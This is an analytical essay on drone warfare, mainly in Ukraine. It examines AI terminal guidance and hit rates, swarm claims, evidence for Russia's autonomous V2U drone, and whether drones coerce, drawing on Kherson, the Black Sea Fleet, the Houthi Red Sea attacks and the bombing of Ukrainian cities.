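Pilots find moving targets hard to hit partly because the video reaches them late. CSIS puts the delay at two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres. Software on the drone avoids the radio delay. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and fits where an FPV drone's front camera usually goes.

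Russia has put a simpler version into mass production. A second study by Bondar, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), describes the Molniya, a cheap winged drone of foam and plywood that began as a garage project. Once the operator has locked onto something, the software follows whatever stands out by its contrast and movement, without identifying what it is. All the mass-produced versions have some software of this kind, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

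The portable jammers that protect vehicles and guns typically reach 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from a kilometre away has begun its final approach before it comes within their range. It will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at the weak point a good pilot would choose. With VGI-9, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards that point if the link holds.

Locking on early also means the human decides sooner. An FPV crew can call off an attack until the last seconds only if its radio link holds, and terminal guidance is meant to work without that link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. If the pilot locks on from that distance and jamming cuts the link just afterwards, nobody can call off the attack, even if the targeted soldiers put up their hands or a family's car pulls in beside them.

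Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or software steered a drone during the last part of its flight. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet, has said its drones hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and a Lancet operator has described an AI feature that takes over just before impact. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS, based on footage of a strike on a sea drone, that a person had probably steered the attacking drone all the way to its target.

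### How much the hit rate improves

For the 2025 study, Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A target that had previously needed eight or nine drones often needed only one or two.

These two claims are easy to check against each other. If every drone has the same probability p of hitting, and each attempt is independent of the others, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1/p:

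| Hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 70% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.25 |

Eight or nine drones per hit would mean a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of the older range, and one or two drones per hit fits the newer range well. This agreement does not confirm the figures, because both sets come from the same study and one may have been calculated from the other.

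Real attempts are seldom independent. If a jammer brought down the first drone, it is probably still running when the second arrives. Suppose that each drone has a 25 per cent chance of hitting a poorly defended target and a 5 per cent chance of hitting a well defended one, and that half of all targets are of each kind. The easy targets take four drones on average and the hard ones twenty, so the overall average is twelve drones per hit. Using the average hit rate of 15 per cent would give only about 6.7. Similarly, if software cannot keep its lock on a camouflaged gun, a second drone with the same software will probably do no better. However, a crew may learn from a miss and approach from another side.

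A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit has to send more drones than the average needed per hit. The chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, again assuming independence. A 90 per cent chance takes 15 drones if each has a 15 per cent hit rate, but only two if each has a 75 per cent hit rate.

CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but that holds only for a rise from 20 per cent, the top of the older range, to between 70 and 80 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. CSIS reports that even highly skilled operators usually succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and Jajcay's team, at 43 per cent, was in that range. For such pilots, reaching 70 to 80 per cent would multiply the hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The software seems to help beginners most, and soldiers can learn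 to use it in half an hour to a day.

All these figures come from Bondar's interviews, and some of the interviewees sell the software. She reports that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, which gives them some support, but a count of sorties with and without the software would be much better evidence. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were only about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year, and users may have chosen missions that suited the AI-enhanced ones.

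By mid-2026 the hit rate for the Ukrainian fleet as a whole was probably still well below 70 per cent. Ukraine seems to have launched roughly 450,000 FPV drones in June, and Fedorov's figure for targets hit by drones of all types in May was 181,000. That is about 0.4 targets per launch, even if FPV drones made every hit. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best results with terminal guidance are a poor guide to the average drone.

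### Several drones under one operator

Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit its target, but each drone still needs a pilot. CSIS puts the crew for a single FPV strike at three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the charge, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If one pilot could direct several drones, an army could attack more often with the same number of pilots.

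In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some Ukrainian units were using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, that lets drones coordinate an attack among themselves. The drones can set the order in which they attack and adjust if one runs low on battery, according to Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. An officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with up to eight, and Swarmer had tested it with 25.

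Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes a newspaper's account of a common mission, in which a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers attack a Russian trench. An operator gives the drones an area to search. Once they have spotted the enemy position, the operator gives the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide which of them will release its bombs, and when.

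Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* explains that without the software, each of the three drones would need its own pilot. The software cuts the number of pilots from three to one, but people still have to prepare and reload the drones, and the operator still chooses the area and orders the attack.

The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* calls such missions routine. But Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher, writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and that current technology is better described as one operator running several machines. By his definition, a true swarm would react collectively to situations nobody had planned for.

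The disagreement about scale is smaller than it looks, because a few units can use the software routinely while it remains rare in the army as a whole. A hundred missions with three drones each make 300 flights, whereas Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

Later reports support Tollast's caution. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality* reports that at a conference in Lviv about four years into the invasion, the military expert Yury Fedorenko said everyone he spoke to about swarms wanted to know where they were. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, found clear progress when she interviewed Swarmer that spring, but nobody would predict when swarms would come into serious use. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt announced in 2021 that its planned combat aircraft, Grom, would command up to ten smaller drones. Grom was still in development in 2024, and CSIS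 found no public evidence that anyone had fielded such a system.

Russia regularly sends large waves of Shahed-type drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities, but a Ukrainian colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, that these "combination attacks" are not swarms. Drones launched together arrive at different times after a 200-kilometre flight, he said, which gives the defenders time to react.

Tollast does not think armies should wait for true swarms. Sceptics predicted in 2007 that even with perfect autonomous systems, a person could not reliably control more than five vehicles, but he says 100 is now possible. In 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 partially autonomous drones in Operation Spiderweb. He calls that attack "swarm-like" and takes it as a sign of what the technology could do.

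### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

Bondar concluded in her 2025 study that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield in Ukraine. Software did parts of the work, but it did not usually find, choose and attack targets by itself. In GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she said that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" there.

A year later she had changed her assessment. The April 2026 study concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and flies an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukraine brought down in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, which an operator could have used to stay in contact with them. Those brought down in October and November had no modem or other communication link. They navigated without GPS. The V2U's onboard Nvidia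 computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used image-recognition network.

The missing radio is good evidence that nobody steers the later V2Us after launch, but weaker evidence that they choose their own targets, since a drone without a radio could fly to coordinates entered before launch. For target choice, CSIS relies on the software in the recovered drones and on how V2Us behave in the air. The most striking incident was in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. However, the drones that Ukraine examined in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have intervened.

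Groups of six or seven V2Us also seem to fly in formation and scatter when air defences hit one of them. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but says it cannot confirm this.

Writing about the V2U in their June 2026 paper, Bondar and Mande say that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. They later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they use different standards of autonomy. If the V2U picks its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The paper's own standard for real autonomy is higher and requires a machine that, given a goal, can plan the route, find the target and work out how to strike. Even that machine would need people to build it, arm it and bring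 it to the launch site.

According to Bondar's later work, it is no longer true that no autonomous weapon operates in Ukraine. The V2U is still an exception, because an operator chooses the target for most other drones.

### Whether speed will push people out

Scharre expects people to lose more of these decisions over time. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2025 that some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", a point at which war moves too fast for people to follow. Armies do not necessarily want this, as his interviewer, Rodriguez, notes, but competition may force them into it. If one army lets software decide in a tenth of a second while its enemy waits ten seconds for an officer, the slower side may lose its drones before it can use them. Each side also knows the other is tempted to hand decisions to software, so each has a reason to do it first. Swarms would add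 to the pressure. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, warns that they could overwhelm people's ability to respond.

Scharre also names obstacles and thinks the change might take several decades. Commanders would have to trust an AI's intelligence greatly before giving it command of all their forces. He expects them to begin with narrower uses, such as planning supplies or drafting battle plans for officers to review. If the AI's plans proved better than their own, commanders might gradually trust it with more.

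Human judgement is harder for software to replace. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place. A faster system would have been worse than Petrov if it had treated the alarm as real.

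In Ukraine, jamming has so far been a bigger reason than speed for moving work from people to software. Pilots let software fly the approach to the target because they may lose the link to the drone, and the V2U's designers seem to have removed its modem for a similar reason. A link that can't be jammed, such as fibre-optic cable, removes that reason for using software, but it would not help against an enemy who was faster.

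Speed matters more in defence than in attack. The Fourth Law plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and take off by themselves to ram incoming FPV drones. An attacking drone first seen 500 metres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in 18 seconds. A soldier could perhaps approve one interception in that time, but probably not a dozen.

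## Whether drones can coerce

Drones that are very good at destroying things may still be useless for coercion, which works only if the people under threat give in. Armies and militant groups have now used drones to back enough demands to show when people comply.

### What coercion needs

Schelling called the ability to do harm "the power to hurt". A coercer needs that power, but also a clear demand, a threat that the target believes, and some assurance that the harm will end if the target complies. All four conditions fit into one inequality. Suppose a government wants to keep something worth V, and would manage to keep it with probability p if it refused to hand it over. If it refuses, it suffers harm H with probability q. If it complies, it loses the thing and still suffers the harm with probability r. Refusing is then worth pV − qH and complying is worth −rH, so the government should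 comply if

(q − r)H > pV

Here H is the attacker's power to hurt, q is the credibility of the threat, and r is high when the assurance is poor. A bigger demand raises V, and a vague one raises r because people who don't know what the attacker wants may suffer even when they try to obey.

Let H be 10, V be 12 and p be one half, so that the right-hand side is 6. If harm is 90 per cent likely after a refusal and 10 per cent likely after compliance, the left-hand side is 8 and the government should give in. If compliance lowers the likelihood of harm only to 70 per cent, the left-hand side is 2 and the government should hold out, although the attacker can do just as much damage. Nobody has such exact numbers in a real war, and the people who suffer the harm often don't make the decision.

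In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape distinguished two ways to coerce from the air, and *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* (Doctor and Walsh, 2021) applies his distinction to drones. Punishment raises H by hurting civilians so that they will press their government to end the war. Denial lowers p by weakening the opponent's forces until the opponent no longer expects to get what it is fighting for. If denial cut p in the example from 0.5 to 0.1, the right-hand side would fall from 6 to 1.2, and the government should concede even with the poor assurance.

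Denial therefore depends less on promises than punishment does. It is also close to brute force, since an army that can no longer fight has few choices left to make. Pape found punishment ineffective in wars between states.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence. Deterrence aims to keep people from starting something, such as driving down a certain road. Compellence aims to make them do something, or stop what they are already doing, and is usually harder because the target has to give in visibly. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser lists explanations for America's poor record at compellence. Some scholars think America demands too much. Sechser's own explanation is that the target fights to protect its reputation, because a powerful state cannot credibly assure it that this demand will be the last.

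### Whether cheap threats are believable

A state can threaten war without intending to fight, so its opponent needs a way to recognise a bluff. Traditionally, a threat is thought to be convincing when the state making it gives something up or puts something at risk. Sterbenz and Trager (2019) describe two ways to do this in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*. A state can spend heavily on preparing for war, for instance by moving an army to a border. Or it can make it harder to back down, as a leader does by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon. A small garrison that any invasion would wipe out does some of both. A drone parked at the border puts nobody at risk and costs little to move, so by this reasoning it should be a poor signal.

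Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues the opposite. She thinks long, inconclusive wars test whether a state can keep going more than whether it dares to start, according to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Drones are cheap enough to use for years, which makes a threat to "stay the course" more believable. They can also make punishment precise and nearly certain, and they inflict heavy losses on the target while the state that sends them loses very little.

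Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at the US National Defense University and Naval War College. She concluded that costly threats were less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones could show resolve in new ways. Officers are better judges of this than the students whom academics often survey. But a survey records what officers think would be convincing, which may differ from what makes a government under threat give in. Zegart was also writing about next-generation drones, in effect unmanned fighter jets, held by a state whose opponent has none. She explicitly excluded quadcopters and the older Predator and Reaper aircraft, so her survey does not directly cover most of the drones in Ukraine.

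Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain defends the traditional view in *Cheap Threats* (2016). She argues that drones, contractors and allies made force so cheap for the United States that its threats no longer showed how determined it was. By her count, six of eleven American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War (55 per cent), but only two of eight did afterwards (25 per cent). In a review of the book, Sechser disputes three of the six successes, including a rumoured nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. If those three are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent, close to the later rate.

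Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that costs almost nothing to carry out. In his reading, America's opponents believed it would bomb them but doubted it would send an army and keep it there, because ground wars were still expensive and Barack Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops in Libya in 2011. If Sechser is right, people may fully believe a threat of drone strikes but also infer from it that the coercer is unwilling to risk much more.

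Sterbenz and Trager accept part of Zegart's argument, but only for unequal opponents. A state is ready to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of war. For a prize worth 10 and an even chance of winning, it would fight at a cost of 2 but not at a cost of 8. Cheap autonomous weapons lower that cost, so more threats are genuine and opponents have more reason to believe them. But the cost also includes the damage the enemy can do in return. If that damage is heavy, war remains costly however cheap the drones are, and a state still has to show its resolve in the old, costly ways.

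A believable threat can still fail if obeying it brings no safety. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto raise this problem in an article on drone strikes against terrorists, summarised in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). They agree that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make drones very effective at increasing the harm terrorists suffer if they carry on. But they think the same qualities make it harder to communicate a clear and credible threat, or to assure anyone of restraint. A militant who knows a drone has been following him for weeks cannot easily tell what he must do to make it stop, or whose promise he could trust.

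Zegart had states in mind, while Grieco and Hutto were writing about terrorist groups, so their conclusions are partly compatible. They still disagree about whether fighting at low risk makes a threat more believable. Zegart also says much less about assurance than Grieco and Hutto do, and assurance matters a great deal in the cases that follow.

### Why militants rarely coerce with drones

Doctor and Walsh looked mainly at three armed groups: Islamic State, Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. They found that militants mostly used drones to help their fighters on the ground. Islamic State carried out 208 recorded drone attacks in Iraq and Syria in 2017. More than half took place in major urban battles, and fewer than 5 per cent were against critical infrastructure.

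One practical reason is that militants seldom have enough safe territory. To deny a state its aims from the air, a group has to attack widely and for a long time, which requires a safe place for its drones, repair shops, intelligence staff and operators. Militants could more easily terrorise civilians with small drones, and Doctor and Walsh find it puzzling that they have done so little of it. Perhaps suicide bombing demonstrates resolve better, or perhaps the groups fear that killing civilians would rally the public behind its government.

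The Houthis came closest to a coercive campaign. Between April 2018 and October 2019 they carried out 115 drone attacks. Of these, 26 were intercepted or hit unknown targets. The other 89 had a different mix of targets from the group's ballistic missiles.

| Target | Drone attacks | Ballistic missile attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian airports and critical infrastructure | 62 | 20 |
| Military bases and troops | 27 | 45 |

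About 70 per cent of these drone attacks were on civilian sites, while about 70 per cent of the missile attacks were on military ones. Doctor and Walsh explain that air defences can stop drones more easily than missiles, so the Houthis kept the missiles for well-defended targets.

The Houthis wanted Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to stop fighting them in Yemen. In September 2019, after claiming an attack on two Saudi oil facilities, they warned the Emirates that dozens of targets there were within range. The Emirates completed their withdrawal in February 2020, and Doctor and Walsh think the Houthis' growing ability to strike the Emirates probably influenced the decision, along with fading hopes of victory. But the Emirates had already announced in July 2019 that they were reducing their forces, so the September warning cannot have started the withdrawal. Saudi Arabia, the Houthis'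 main opponent, did not withdraw.

### Driving civilians out of Kherson

Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Kherson from March to November 2022. They still hold the opposite bank of the Dnipro and have shelled the city since the occupation ended. In mid-2024 they began hunting its civilians with small drones. That September, a Russian channel on the messaging app Telegram told residents to leave "before the leaves fall" or, as a last resort, to move to the northern district beyond the railway. A paper by the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine includes this and similar posts (UN Human Rights Council, 2025). The channels were unofficial, but they often posted videos of the attacks, and their posts suggested links with Russian military units.

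The harm was frequent enough to make the threat believable. According to The Hill's *Russia’s drone ‘safaris’ haunt Ukrainians in front-line city*, Kherson's governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, put the number of drone attacks at 2,000 to 3,000 a week across about 390 square miles, or roughly one a day for every square mile. By October 2025, local authorities had counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured by short-range drones in Kherson and two neighbouring provinces since July 2024, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025). The commission's investigators examined more than 500 videos and established where 247 of them were filmed.

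In May 2025 the commission concluded that Russian forces "may have committed" forcible transfer, the crime against humanity of driving people from where they lawfully live. By October it had concluded that they did commit it. It found that drone attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, carried out as part of a coordinated policy, had forced thousands of people to leave. Russia did not answer the commission's questions.

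Some of the threats had narrower aims, and their results are easier to judge. Telegram posts said drones would attack taxis, videos showed drones hitting civilian cars, and taxis stopped serving the areas at risk. Other posts warned the emergency services that they would become "a priority target", and fire engines and ambulances often could not reach people who needed them. A woman stopped hanging her laundry outside because it would show somebody lived there. A man upriver said drones arrived within 15 to 20 minutes if their operators saw repair work. In each case the operators could see whether people were obeying, and people could obey by not doing something.

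Leaving home is a much larger concession. The Telegram channels also offered little assurance, and in June 2025 one announced that the strike zone would expand. Distance could provide that assurance instead. A small drone has a limited range, so a family that moves far enough away is safe from it whether or not its pilot keeps his word.

Many people still stayed. The commission found that most of them were older, could not move easily, could not afford to leave, or were looking after relatives or property. *Human safari, everything is flying here* (2026), a film report, includes a family with three children who locked themselves in a windowless house and refused to go. It also shows police and volunteers trying to evacuate such families. An elderly man agreed to leave only after Russian forces had completely destroyed his home. The commission heard similar accounts from people who had chosen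 to stay until drones wrecked their houses. These people left because the attackers had already carried out the threat and destroyed their homes, which is closer to brute force than to coercion.

About 65,000 people remain in the city, compared with nearly 300,000 before the invasion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *About 65,000 people remain in Kherson*. Drones cannot account for the whole decline, because many residents left during the occupation or under the artillery fire that followed. The head of the city's administration blames drones, guns and mines, and the commission also attributes some of the destruction to drones and artillery combined. The commission's interviews are better evidence than the population figures because they record why particular people left.

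Why Russia wanted the riverbank empty is less clear. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces are positioned throughout Kherson, including in two heavily attacked districts, and fire on Russian troops from there. The commission found no sign of soldiers at or near the bombing sites it investigated. Both can be true, because a district may contain soldiers even if none are at or near the bus stop a drone attacks. Russia may have hoped that driving out civilians would make the city harder to defend, but Ukraine still holds it.

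Drones can also stop people from leaving. UN monitors report that short-range drones and mines trapped thousands of civilians in and around the town of Oleshky, on the Russian-held bank of the Dnipro, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *До 6 тис цивільних лишаються в прифронтових громадах на ТОТ Херсонщини* (2026, in Ukrainian). Ukrainian forces fly drones over this area, although the monitors could not establish who was responsible for each attack. The town's last grocery closed in January, and by late June it had gone a month without a food delivery. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, has found that short-range drones along the front have displaced some people and prevented the evacuation of others.

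Drones had given the residents of Oleshky plenty to fear, but large numbers got out safely only when an agreement between the two governments assured them that both armies would hold their fire. The local truce began in late October 2026, and a joint operation let people choose between going to Ukrainian-held territory, going to Russian-held territory and staying with fresh supplies. The Korea Times' *Civilians in Ukraine's Kherson prepare for return of war* (2026) describes it as the most significant truce since the invasion began.

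### The Russian fleet leaves Crimea

Ukraine had almost no navy when it set out to drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast. It did not offer the fleet safety in return for leaving, and kept trying to sink the ships wherever they were. The campaign was therefore denial rather than punishment, aimed at stopping Russia from blockading Ukrainian ports and landing troops.

In October 2022, sea drones and aircraft together attacked the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea. The sea drones were low, fast boats packed with explosive, which operators steered by satellite link. They were a serious danger to ships in harbour, but the fleet also faced missiles, which had sunk its flagship, the *Moskva*, that April. In September 2023, cruise missiles wrecked a submarine and a landing ship in dry dock at Sevastopol and hit the fleet's headquarters. By early October,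 satellite images showed that many of the most valuable ships had moved to Novorossiysk, on the Russian mainland.

The missile strikes of September 2023 probably did more than sea drones to make the Russian fleet leave Sevastopol. Sea drones helped to make the port unsafe and later made it dangerous to return, but they sank their best-known targets, including the missile boat *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*, in early 2024, after much of the fleet had left. Neither weapon required Ukrainian troops to land and take the port.

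Moving to Novorossiysk reduced the risk to the ships but did not end it, since a sea drone had already damaged a landing ship there in August 2023. Russia's loss was also limited, because its warships still fired cruise missiles at Ukraine and its army still held Crimea. But the fleet could no longer enforce a blockade in the western Black Sea. Ukraine opened its own shipping corridor in August 2023, a month after Russia left the agreement that protected grain exports, and cargo ships returned to Odesa in large numbers.

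### Merchant ships avoid the Red Sea

In November 2023 the Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, on the route between Asia and the Suez Canal. They demanded that shipowners keep ships with links to Israel out of these waters, and later extended the demand to American and British ships. They also made a far larger demand, that Israel end its war in Gaza and let in food and medicine.

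The Houthis attacked more than a hundred ships over about a year with air drones, sea drones and missiles. Missiles caused some of the worst losses. One killed three sailors on the *True Confidence* in March 2024, and another damaged the *Rubymar* so badly that it sank. The *Tutor* sank that June after a sea drone hit it. In the campaign's first major success, armed men landed by helicopter on the *Galaxy Leader*, a car carrier, took over the bridge, captured the crew of 25 and brought the ship to a Yemeni port. An explosive drone could have damaged the ship, but seizing it required people with hands.

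Most large container lines sent their ships round southern Africa instead, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half in 2024. For a shipowner, complying was expensive but bearable. The detour typically added ten days or more to a voyage between Asia and Europe, but customers paid much of the extra cost and owners gave up nothing permanent, so V in the inequality was small. A few hits among thousands of passages were enough to make owners comply, because each had to consider his own crew, ship and insurance premium.

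The Houthis' demand was not always clear, since some of the ships they attacked had weak or outdated links to Israel. Some crews broadcast that they were Chinese or had nothing to do with Israel, hoping the attackers would spare them. Poor identification raised r, because a ship could comply with the demand and still get hit. Owners could avoid that danger by staying away, so the uncertainty drove off more ships than the demand covered.

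Israel did not end its war when the Houthis demanded it. A truce with Hamas began in January 2025, after more than a year of negotiation and heavy fighting in Gaza, and the Houthis then paused their attacks. Most container lines still kept to the longer route, because the lack of assurance that had driven them from the Red Sea also discouraged them from returning.

### The bombardment of Ukrainian cities

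Russia launched roughly 55,000 long-range attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, about 150 a day, some of them decoys. In June 2024 Vladimir Putin had publicly demanded that Ukraine withdraw from all of four provinces that Russia claimed, including large areas Russian forces had not captured, and give up its bid to join NATO. If Russia meant the bombardment to extract those concessions, it is the largest test so far of whether drones can coerce a state.

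In the winter of 2025–26 temperatures fell to minus 21 degrees, and Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system left millions of people with long interruptions to their heat, electricity, water and gas. Some elderly people stayed in unheated flats during air raids because a power cut could trap them in the lift on the way to a shelter. The UN commission took testimony from 255 people who had lived through that winter. Its conclusion, that Russia was deliberately depriving civilians of essential services and making them suffer, describes punishment in Pape's sense (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure amount to crimes against humanity*).

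Ukraine was still fighting at the start of November 2026, and Russian attacks had not eased. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026) report in *The number of civilian casualties from long-range Russian attacks has increased* that civilian casualties from long-range weapons were 55 per cent higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

Missiles did a large part of the damage. An attack on one night in early June 2026 killed at least 22 civilians and injured 145, and Ukrainian authorities reported how many weapons of each kind got through (Interfax-Ukraine, *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher*, 2026).

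| Weapon | Launched | Struck a target | Share that struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 656 | 33 | 5% |
| Missiles | 73 | 33 | 45% |

Russia launched 656 drones, about nine for every missile, but 33 of each struck. Missiles also carry larger warheads. A Shahed-type drone usually carries 50 to 90 kilograms of explosive, so 33 of them would bring at most about 3 tonnes. Thirty of the missiles that struck were ballistic, and if all thirty had been Iskanders, with warheads of about 480 kilograms, they would have brought more than 14 tonnes. The drones probably helped the missiles get through by keeping air defences busy, but a night when Russia used both doesn't show what the drones would have achieved by themselves.

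Ukraine may have refused to give in for several reasons. Russia demanded land and independence, so V was enormous, and neither drones nor missiles could stop the Ukrainian army from defending them. Russia's assurances were also weak. A government that hands over fortified towns is less able to resist the next demand, which is the fear Sechser describes. Russian officials also gave other reasons for the bombing. They presented the June attack as an answer to a Ukrainian strike on the occupied town of Starobilsk, and Ukrainians could learn little from that explanation about what would make the attacks stop. Ukraine could also hit back at Russian energy sites, and Sterbenz and Trager expect cheap weapons to change little in that kind of contest.

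The campaign did not force Ukraine to surrender, but it wore down power stations and used up Ukraine's scarce interceptors. Russia made these gains by brute force rather than coercion, though they alone may have been enough to make the campaign worthwhile for Russia.

### Which demands drones have enforced

Drones have been best at enforcing demands to keep away. Taxi drivers stayed out of parts of Kherson, and most container ships stayed out of the Red Sea. Sea drones and missiles helped keep a fleet out of Sevastopol. Each driver or captain could comply without waiting for a government to surrender, and could reach safety by avoiding the areas under attack. The attacker could also see from the air whether they had obeyed.

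Drones have been less reliable at making people abandon their homes. They drove out thousands along the Dnipro, but other residents stayed because they were too old, too poor or unwilling to go, and many left only when they no longer had a house. People with nowhere to go cannot comply, however frightened they are. Even where people left, the attackers had to keep flying drones, since residents could return once the danger passed.

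No case here shows drones alone forcing a government to give up territory or end a war. The Emirates' withdrawal from Yemen comes closest to a political success, but it had begun before the Houthis made their clearest threat. Leaders who meet such demands make a permanent concession in exchange for a promise, and drones don't make that promise easier to believe.

Making people stay and obey is different from making them leave. A soldier who surrenders to a robot has to follow its directions at close range, and a forced labourer has to keep working day after day. We can infer little about either case from empty roads and diverted ships, because the drivers and captains obeyed by getting out of reach.

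## Whether unmanned systems can take and hold ground

An army can deny ground to its enemy without entering it, by making it too dangerous to cross or stay in. Taking ground means removing the enemy and moving in, and holding it means still being there after a counterattack. Governing it also requires lasting control of the people who live there. Drones in Ukraine have denied ground on a huge scale. Since late 2024, Ukrainian units have also claimed to have taken positions with machines alone, and one unit says a single robot held a crossroads for six weeks.

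### How drones deny ground

The kill zone is the belt along the front in which drones attack most things that move. Its reported width varies, partly because it keeps growing. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, reports that the zone used to extend 15 kilometres from the front line. It is now wider because drones' fibre-optic cables easily reach 25 kilometres and larger drones can carry FPV drones part of the way. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) puts the distance at 20 kilometres. Melkozerova's *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (2026) describes a 50-kilometre death trap behind the Russian front. Within these distances, most FPV kills happen close to the front.

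Armoured vehicles do badly in the kill zone because they are easy to see and must cross ground the defenders have mined. On 27 October 2025, Russia sent 29 of them towards two villages near Dobropillia, hoping fog and rain would keep the drones away. They came in groups of four or five, by different routes and at different times. Euromaidan Press' *Six-hour tank assault, 29 armored vehicles, zero breakthroughs* (2025) reports that mines, artillery and drones stopped the attack and destroyed 15 vehicles, and that FPV drones hunted the infantry who dismounted. These are the defenders' figures. The attack failed even though nearly half the vehicles survived, so drones can deny ground without destroying everything.

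Drones also deny ground indirectly, by attacking the roads that supply it. Soldiers in a trench need food, water, ammunition and a way out for the wounded. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that moving in and out of frontline positions has become the most dangerous task for Ukrainian troops, and that units are short of pick-up trucks because they have lost so many on these trips. A truck with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round trip would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten (0.9¹⁰).

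Battlefield air interdiction means using aircraft to attack supplies and reinforcements close enough behind the front to affect the fighting there. For three years, air defences and jamming kept Russia and Ukraine from doing this with crewed aircraft or drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine achieved something similar from the ground in 2022, when its HIMARS rocket launchers stopped Russian forces from using the Antonivsky Bridge near Kherson. By August 2025, Russia had adapted FPV drones and loitering munitions to reach the area just behind the Ukrainian front. The institute (2025) thinks this had a limited interdiction effect and probably helped Russia advance in five sectors, including Lyman and Pokrovsk. It infers this partly from the timing, but troops short of food and ammunition are easier to push back.

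### How infantry still gets through

For about a year before the Dobropillia attack, Russia had relied mostly on infiltration, in which small groups of infantry slip between Ukrainian positions. Men walking at 4 kilometres an hour take five hours to cover 20 kilometres, whereas a truck at 50 kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes. But men on foot can lie still under a tree or in a cellar when they hear a drone. At Kupiansk in September 2025, the Kyiv Independent describes Ukrainian drone and artillery crews "chasing shadows" as small Russian groups, covered by drones, moved through dense autumn foliage and re-entered the city, which Ukraine had liberated three years earlier.

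Suppose twenty men set out separately, and drones stop each of them with a probability of 80 per cent. On average four get through, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

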